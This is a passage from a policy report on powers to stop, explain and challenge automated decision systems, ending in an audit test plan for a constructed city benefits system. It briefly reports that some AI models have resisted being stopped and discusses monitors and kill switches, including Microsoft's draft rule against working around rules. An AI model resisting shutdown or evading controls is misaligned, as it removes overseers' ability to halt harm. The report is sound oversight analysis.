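OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards the company has since introduced, including a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that models now train without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online.

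This goes further than the frameworks Perez examined, because it applies to a running model. But the 35-second figure is for research jobs, not a customer's agent, and is counted from when someone gives the order. Noticing the problem can take much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert about suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear it in that time.

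At the constructed shop's rate of ten wrong refunds a minute, these times would lead to very different losses:

| Time until the agent stops | Wrong refunds | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 6 | €360 |
| 30 minutes and 35 seconds | 306 | €18,360 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,500 | €90,000 |

Once a halt takes only 35 seconds, the shop gains almost nothing from making it faster and a lot from noticing the fault sooner. Faults can be hard to notice when an agent goes wrong gradually, through steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. The shop could at least set an alert for any hour in which refunds are twice the usual total.

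Microsoft has focused on how the model itself should behave, and its draft code of conduct from September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task. Its models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The company wasn't yet using the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

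Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that some models have resisted being stopped. It therefore makes sense to train models to accept being stopped, but a company can't rely on that training alone, because it may fail just when someone needs to stop the model. Perez concludes that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter or get around. In the constructed shop, cancelling the payment password would work whether or not the model cooperated.

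An older Microsoft document, the 2022 Responsible AI Standard, may be more useful to a customer. It tells developers to describe how they would turn a feature off and how long the change would take to reach all its users. Perez objects that it assumes developers can turn the feature off but doesn't require them to build a way to do so.

All these promises also let the company decide when to use its own switch. None gives the shop, its customers or a company under attack a way to demand a halt.

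### Who should hold a public power to halt

If an agent runs on a general-purpose model, the European Commission can already require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can't use this power against the other companies whose servers and tools keep the agent running.

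The United States has no law made for this purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The response would have to match the severity of the incident, and developers would have to preserve records for investigators.

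A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, while the order stayed in force. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court. If this procedure had applied to Fable 5, Anthropic could have had a formal answer by 19 June. But Perez reads the bill as allowing an order only after a defined incident. Since nobody had shown any harm from Fable 5, the Secretary might have had no power to stop it. Perez also notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it.

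Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three more proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none is law yet. Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to require human approval at important points, such as before a payment or other irreversible action.

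| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse to approve an advanced model before its release |
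| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Place evaluators inside companies, block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation that uses the agent | Limit the agent's access and require human approval |

Requiring approval before release would not remove the need for a power to stop a running model. Anthropic, the US government, British government testers and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the US government ordered a stop three days after the launch. Approving a model also can't settle whether the shop in the constructed example should give an agent its payment password.

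Singapore's advice fits the shop best. If a person had to approve every refund above €50, someone would probably have noticed the fault within minutes. But the shop could legally ignore the advice, and careless companies are the most likely to do so. The American proposals would bind the largest developers, but they are designed for catastrophes, so a regulator would be very unlikely to use them over €90,000 in wrong refunds. For ordinary failures, the shop will have to rely on its own controls and its contracts.

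### The case against a central power to halt

A central authority would find it hard to stop an agent completely. To stop the shop's agent, the authority would have to reach the AI company, the cloud company, the payment service and the shop, tell them what order to act in, and confirm that each had acted. Perez thinks that giving one body power over every site would concentrate this difficulty in that body, and that dividing the power among several agencies would make it worse. He proposes that each company maintain a way to stop its own part, and that a supervising agency have emergency power to order its use.

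A halt can also harm people who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about businesses that depend on a model the government might shut down. The risk is greater for a hospital than for a shop. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments.

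Officials could also misuse the power by acting on weak evidence or threatening to halt the products of a company that had displeased them. The threat alone might be enough to make the company give in, since it could lose many of its customers before a court ruled. An attacker who impersonated the authority could do similar damage.

OpenAI has argued for a weaker public role. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), the company proposed in June that federal evaluations of the most capable models be mandatory before release, but said regulators shouldn't decide whether companies may deploy them. Limiting regulators in this way would make it harder for officials to abuse their position. But if evaluators found a serious danger, the company that stood to profit from the model would still decide whether to release it.

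The Fable 5 suspension weakens the case against a statutory power to stop AI models. The government had no law designed for that purpose, so it used an export law, and the stop was broader and came with less explanation than a good statute would allow. Congress could enact the limits that Perez suggests for emergency orders and require a quick review by someone outside the agency. It would also have to prevent officials from avoiding those limits by issuing another export order.

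## Testing whether these powers exist in a deployed system

The constructed city's framework names a holder, a deputy, a time limit and a default state for each power. But nobody can tell from the framework whether the payments manager, who should stop the system when the head of benefits is away, has ever logged in to it.

### Why a written procedure proves so little

Suppose 100 cities use software to suspend benefits, and only 50 of them could stop it overnight. A stop procedure is easy to write, so 48 of those 50 have one, and so do 45 of the 50 that couldn't stop the software. An outsider who learns that a city has a procedure should raise their estimate of the chance that it can stop its software from 50% to only 52%, because 48 of the 93 cities with a procedure can. Now suppose every city holds a surprise drill. Of the cities that can stop their software, 48 pass, and two of the cities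 that can't also pass, by luck or cheating. There is then a 96% chance that a city that passes can stop its software. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever an organisation can easily write the document without having the power and can't easily pass the drill without it. A tester can still use the document to learn who should act and how quickly.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers.

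This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this test. Two firms can use the same software and have different duties. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't distinguish an employer that the law doesn't cover from one that ignores it. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

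Readers also learn little about the tools from the published reports. These compare how often a tool selects people from each group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the ratio 0.8. American regulators often treat anything lower as a sign of discrimination. If the tool also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Some employers had also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

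In the smaller Cornell sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a rejected applicant sue, so employers have a reason to publish only favorable results.

### What New York's auditors learned by telephoning

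The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, tested the city's enforcement of the same law by having auditors call 311, the city's public hotline, and try to complain about automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the agency in charge. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, and that the system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

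The agency replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations. But it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and because the city loses three in four complaints, the agency would receive few even if violations were common. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why so few people complain.

The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the agency's own review of the published audits of 32 companies. The agency had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The agency had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it had done neither. An outsider who only read the workbook would therefore have had too favorable an impression of the agency's reviews.

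### Explaining: reconstruct thirty old decisions

To test whether the constructed city can explain its decisions, the chief auditor picks 30 past suspensions at random, including at least ten from before the latest model update. The auditor uses the payment software's list of cancelled transfers because some decisions may be missing from the model's own log. The city then has five working days to produce the source records, rerun the version of the model used for each decision and reproduce the original scores. It must also test the explanations in its letters to tenants. For example, if a letter said that the software would not have suspended a tenant with a March income of €1,100, the city must rerun her case with that income and check whether the software still suspends her.

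The test measures the share of decisions that the city reconstructs correctly and in time. The city should reconstruct all 30, but that wouldn't prove its records are complete. If it could reconstruct only 90% of its decisions, it would still reconstruct every decision in a random sample of 30 about 4% of the time.

The city could cheat by adjusting the inputs until they produce the old score. The audit office can prevent this by receiving its own copy of the inputs and scores every night. The city could also put the files in order beforehand if it knew which cases would be tested, so the auditor shouldn't choose them until the day the test starts. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that auditors are used to asking employees why they made a decision, which doesn't work if the software has kept no record of the reasons for a decision.

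People outside an organisation can run a weaker version of this test by requesting their data. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues recruited customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer sent the same request, translated into the local language, asking how the insurer had set their home insurance premium. The answers had gaps, and Dexe and colleagues suggest that differences between the GDPR's language versions may explain some of the variation. In their earlier test of seven Swedish insurers, three explained nothing about the basics of how the insurance worked, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review. The insurers might not have fully automated their pricing decisions, in which case they might not have owed an explanation.

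Regulators had a similar impression. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which completed the survey. These authorities reported that companies rarely or never provided most kinds of information that could help people understand an automated decision, often citing trade secrets. Both studies predate the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so companies may disclose more now.

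A high response rate doesn't show that the responses were adequate. A city would have a response rate of 100% if it answered all its tenants with the vague letter about an "increased risk". In ten earlier studies of ordinary data requests, listed in a table in *Let My Data Go* (2026), between 55% and 100% of organisations responded. But Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, examined what major online services sent back and found that none met every legal requirement.

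### Challenging: send appeals with a known answer

The auditor can test the challenge route much as the Comptroller did, by making 40 appeals over a month, ten each by telephone, by post, by web form and at the counter. The appeals are for invented tenants whose accounts the city has set up for the test. The suspension is wrong in 30 cases, where the appeal includes evidence of the error, and right in the other ten. Some of the messages should be as unclear as real ones, such as "I don't understand why you stopped my money".

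The auditor times each appeal from when someone sends it until the payment software shows the result, because a letter saying the benefit will resume doesn't restart the payments. At least 38 of the 40 appeals should reach a reviewer, who should decide all of those within ten working days and get at least 36 right. If the constructed city lost appeals at the same rate as New York's hotline, only ten would reach a reviewer.

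Including ten unjustified appeals prevents a reviewer who suspects a test from passing by restoring every payment. Staff could also pause the count of their response time by asking for another document. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher sent data requests to the 543 data brokers registered in California and, when a broker asked for more information, didn't count the time taken to reply. Excluding that time is fair to the city, but the auditor should also count how often the city asks, because a tenant may give up at each extra request.

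The same study shows why an auditor has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. It excluded 89 brokers, including eight whose websites nobody could open, which makes sense for a study of how companies answer requests. But a form that doesn't load has the same effect on a tenant as a refusal, so an auditor should count it as one. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), five workers requested their data from the outsourcing companies Teleperformance and Sama. Teleperformance sent one of them a new procedure with a broken link, and the worker had to return to the form that had already failed. The exchanges took from November 2024 to March 2025. An auditor who only read the procedure might have missed the broken link.

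### Delaying: compare the hold with the money

Under the constructed city's rules, a suspension has no effect while a tenant's objection is open. The auditor can check this without inventing any tenants. At 25 objections a day, the city holds 1,500 suspensions in 60 working days, and a computer can compare all of them with the payment records. The auditor counts the held suspensions that had any effect, including a missed payment, a debt notice or a message telling the landlord that the benefit has stopped. The city passes only if the count is zero.

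The comparison needs two independent sources because the city's log may show a case as "on hold" while the payment software, which never received the message, cancels the transfer. Michigan's unemployment agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refund even though he had protested in time. European trading firms face a similar problem with lost or duplicated orders, so *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to reconcile their own logs with records from exchanges and brokers.

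A city could still pass by recording its holds late. Suppose an objection arrives on Friday afternoon, the payment software cancels the transfer that night, and a clerk enters the objection on Monday. The log shows a hold that began on Monday and that nobody violated. The auditor should therefore count each hold from the time the objection arrived, using the postmark or the server's record of the web form. The auditor should also sample cancelled transfers and look for objections that never became holds, because the city could otherwise get a perfect result by refusing most requests.

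### Stopping: one drill everyone expects and one nobody does

An announced drill tests whether the switch works. The city picks a quiet afternoon, the engineers stand by, and the head of benefits stops the system and restarts it under the city's own rule. If this fails, there is no point in testing further. An unannounced drill also tests whether the alarm reaches someone who can act. The auditor chooses the day, tells the head of benefits not to take part, and leaves her deputy, the payments manager, in charge.

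A first attempt in the constructed city might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:00 | The auditor sends an alarm that everyone's recorded income has doubled |
| 16:40 | The duty officer reads it |
| 18:10 | The duty officer reaches the payments manager |
| 18:15 | The payments manager finds that her account can't stop the system |
| 18:55 | An engineer gives her access and she orders the stop |
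| 18:56 | Her screen shows that the system has stopped |
| 00:20 | A second server, missing from the city's list, sends the night's last suspension |

The last affected decision came 8 hours and 20 minutes after the alarm, and the night's suspensions went out, even though the city could truthfully report that it stopped the system within a minute of the order. To pass, the city must prevent every suspension in that night's run. The auditor should take the end time from the payment records, because the screen was wrong. This drill did no additional harm, because the city would have made those suspensions anyway.

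The EU regulation already requires trading firms to practise some of this. They must review and test their arrangements for shutting down algorithms every year, and periodically test their out-of-hours contact procedures so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. They must also stress-test their controls, including the kill function, every year at twice the highest volume of the past six months, without affecting live trading. These rules don't require a drill to be unannounced or run by the deputy, so a firm could comply by testing only when its best staff are present.

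A city could make its drill easier in the same way, by choosing a week when nobody is on holiday or warning the deputy in advance. It could also rely on the provider's help. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, advises that trading firms should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or intervention. The auditor can test whether the city can do the same by asking the provider not to answer calls during the drill.

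### Planted errors and the trouble with override rates

The test appeals cover only reviews that tenants request. Under the city's plan, reviewers also check suspensions that follow an unusual month of income, without waiting for a tenant to object. The auditor can test these checks by mixing files with known errors into the reviewers' normal work.

Suppose reviewers receive 60 such files over a month and correct 15, which means they catch 25% of the errors. Another 60 files might have given a somewhat different result. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, runs from about 16% to 37%. The city can conclude that its reviewers miss most such errors, but it can't tell from this test whether they catch a sixth of them or a third.

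The total can also hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. If the auditor planted 15 errors of each of four kinds, 15 corrections could mean that reviewers caught about a quarter of each kind. It could also mean that they caught all 15 back-pay errors and missed every file with a stranger's wages, a wrongly counted allowance or an outdated rent. More time per file might help in the first case, but the second probably requires training or a better screen.

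Reviewers could catch all 60 errors by reversing every suspension they see, so the auditor should add 60 files in which the suspension was correct. A reasonable pass mark would be at least 54 errors corrected and no more than six correct suspensions reversed. With 54 of 60, the confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so the city could be fairly confident that reviewers catch at least four in five errors. The experiments on human oversight suggest that many teams would fail. If the city's team failed, the city would know that its review protects fewer tenants than it had assumed.

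Many organisations would cite their override rate instead, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. It costs nothing to collect but says little on its own. In each of these constructed offices, reviewers override 20 of 1,000 suspensions, or 2%:

| Office | Wrong suspensions | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
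| Worse software, hurried reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Worse software, reviewers who guess | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

If reviewers change none of 300 cases, the true override rate is probably below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of producing no overrides. But even a rate of zero could mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers are approving everything.

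The city can interpret the override rate if it knows the error rate from a random sample. If the error rate is 10%, about 30 of the 300 suspensions are wrong. Reviewers who caught only one in ten of those errors would override 1% of cases, so an override rate of zero suggests that these reviewers catch even fewer. The city can also use the planted files to estimate the error rate from the override rate. If reviewers catch 25% of errors, rarely reverse a correct decision and override 2% of cases, then about 8% of the suspensions are wrong. Because the 25% is uncertain, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 13%. This method only works if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

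Managers can make the test files easier, for example by inventing tenants with implausible names, so the auditor should build the files from old cases with changed names. Reviewers might also work more slowly during the test month, so the auditor should spread the files over many weeks and compare the time spent per case with other months.

### Who should run the tests

Caetano and colleagues describe a common division of labour in companies, the three lines of defence. The business unit manages its own risks, a separate risk and compliance team checks that the rules are followed, and internal auditors report directly to the board. In the constructed city, the casework manager could check a few reconstructions every week, since she can fix a missing record the same day, but she shouldn't decide whether the city passes. The chief auditor should draw the samples and run the surprise drill,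 and an outside body such as a state audit office should repeat some of the tests.

Trading firms are an example of how self-assessment can work. Every year they must assess their algorithms, governance and compliance with the rules. The firm's risk management team writes a report, its internal auditors check it if it has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. ESMA expects the firm to go through the rules article by article and say whether it complies with each.

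Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the latest self-assessments of ten firms in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Their quality had improved since 2018, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had left out whole parts of the rules, such as those on outsourced IT, and some had outdated policies. In some cases, the firm's list of algorithms didn't say who was approved to operate them, so staff in a drill would first have to settle who may act. Some firms had asked external auditors to review the assessment, which often produced a list of improvements that the firm then tracked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator obtained attestations, which are formal assurances of progress, from two firms. Someone would still have to repeat the test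 to check whether those firms had done what they promised.

An independent tester also needs access to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's hiring rules largely leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Employers usually rent these tools, so they may be unable to give an auditor access to the model. The constructed city should write the auditor's access into its contract with the provider. The city also needs a complete list of its systems, because nobody will test one that isn't listed. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City's agencies still had no complete inventory of their AI tools three years after the Comptroller first criticised their oversight.

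### Tests that could hurt someone

A planted error must never go into a real tenant's live file, because a careless reviewer would then cut off her rent. The auditor should plant errors in copies of files and block the payment software from acting on them. Stopping the live software as a drill is safe if it only suspends benefits. If it also approved new claims, the city should practise on a separate copy of the software so that no applicant has to wait.

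Protecting people can make a test less informative. The Cornell students didn't send any applications, because a fake one could have hurt their chances with a future employer, so they couldn't see the notices that employers send only to applicants. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing applicants, but an invented applicant may fail an identity check that a real person would pass. Outsiders who invent a benefit claimant might be committing fraud, so they should work with real tenants who agree to take part, or get the city's permission first.

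Consent is important even when a test involves only a data request, because a volunteer's file could be sent to a stranger. For *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), researchers contacted 341 organisations. Almost half of those that handled the request had flaws in how they identified the person or sent the data, and these flaws could compromise users' privacy.

Test cases also take reviewers' time away from real tenants. At half an hour each, 40 appeals and 120 planted files take 80 hours, or more than 11 working days for one reviewer. The city should add staff for the test month or spread the work out. It should tell reviewers that tests take place, without saying when. It should use the results to improve training and workloads. Punishing individual reviewers for missed errors would give them a reason to reverse any decision that looked like a test.

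### Won't the tests become theatre?

An organisation that knows how it will be tested can learn to pass the test without otherwise improving. A city that has to reconstruct 30 decisions every spring, for example, might keep excellent records only at that time of year. *Null Compliance* cites earlier research on air pollution, which found that firms and the auditors they hired had reported false measurements, and that official readings were biased where local politicians could influence the location of the monitors. Measurements also tend to become less reliable once a decision depends on them.

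The best protection is to have someone else choose the cases and dates. If the auditor can pick any suspension from the past year, the easiest way to prepare is to keep good records of all of them. Faking a result also takes the cooperation of more people than writing a misleading policy. To fake the stop drill, the city would have to alter the payment records, which its bank and 400 tenants could contradict.

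The objection is stronger when failing has no consequences. New York's agency declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found, so some of the employers may never hear about them. The constructed city can avoid this if the auditor renews its expiring approval only after the city passes. It should also publish the failures. If the city has passed every test for five years, the tests are probably too easy.

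Passing these tests honestly can still make a bad rule look respectable. Abiri makes this point about online platforms that set up court-like bodies to hear appeals. These bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify the company having so much power over public speech. Similarly, the city could pass every test while suspending people under an income limit that is far too low for a family of five. The tests show whether a tenant can get an explanation, a hearing and her money back under the existing rules, but the council still has to decide whether those rules are fair.

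### A test plan for the housing benefit system

Before launch, the constructed city has no past suspensions to examine. It could run the system for a month without letting it stop any payments, which would give the auditor about 8,000 trial decisions. The explanation test would use these, and the provider would update the model halfway through so that some of them came from an older version. For the hold test, the software would process trial payments and trial objections alongside the real ones. The drills would measure the last trial suspension. The plan fits on a page:

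| Power | Procedure | Pass mark | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Reconstruct 30 random decisions within five working days | All 30 | Every quarter |
| Challenge | Send 40 appeals through four channels | 38 reach a reviewer, who decides each within ten working days; at least 36 right | Every quarter |
| Delay | Compare every hold with the payment records | No held decision takes effect | Every month |
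| Stop | One announced drill, then one unannounced with the deputy in charge | No suspension in the night after the alarm | Twice a year |
| Review before suspension | Mix in 60 wrong and 60 correct files | At least 54 errors corrected, at most six correct files reversed | Once a year |

The chief auditor runs all five tests and publishes the results, including the failures. Each failed test needs a named person to fix the cause and a date for a retest with new cases.

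A failed stop drill should block the launch, because the city would have no reliable way to limit the damage from any other fault. The launch should also be blocked if even one decision takes effect while it is on hold. A software fault that lets one decision through will usually let others through under the same condition, and the tenant loses her rent money while following the letter's instructions. A failure on the appeals should also block the launch, because many tenants wouldn't get the review promised in the letter.

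The explanation test allows a little more judgement. If the city can't reconstruct one decision because a single record is damaged, it can repair the record-keeping and draw another 30 decisions. If the provider has deleted the old version of the model, the launch should wait until the contract requires the provider to keep old versions.

Poor results on the planted files would show that the city can't rely on reviewers to catch errors after an unusual month of income, which is where 35 of the 40 daily errors occur. The city could still launch the system without automatic suspensions for the 70 cases a day that follow such a month, and let caseworkers contact those tenants before deciding. The other 330 suspensions a day could go ahead, with about five errors, if the four remaining tests had shown that the five tenants affected could find out what happened, object, keep their money in the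 meantime and get the decision reversed.
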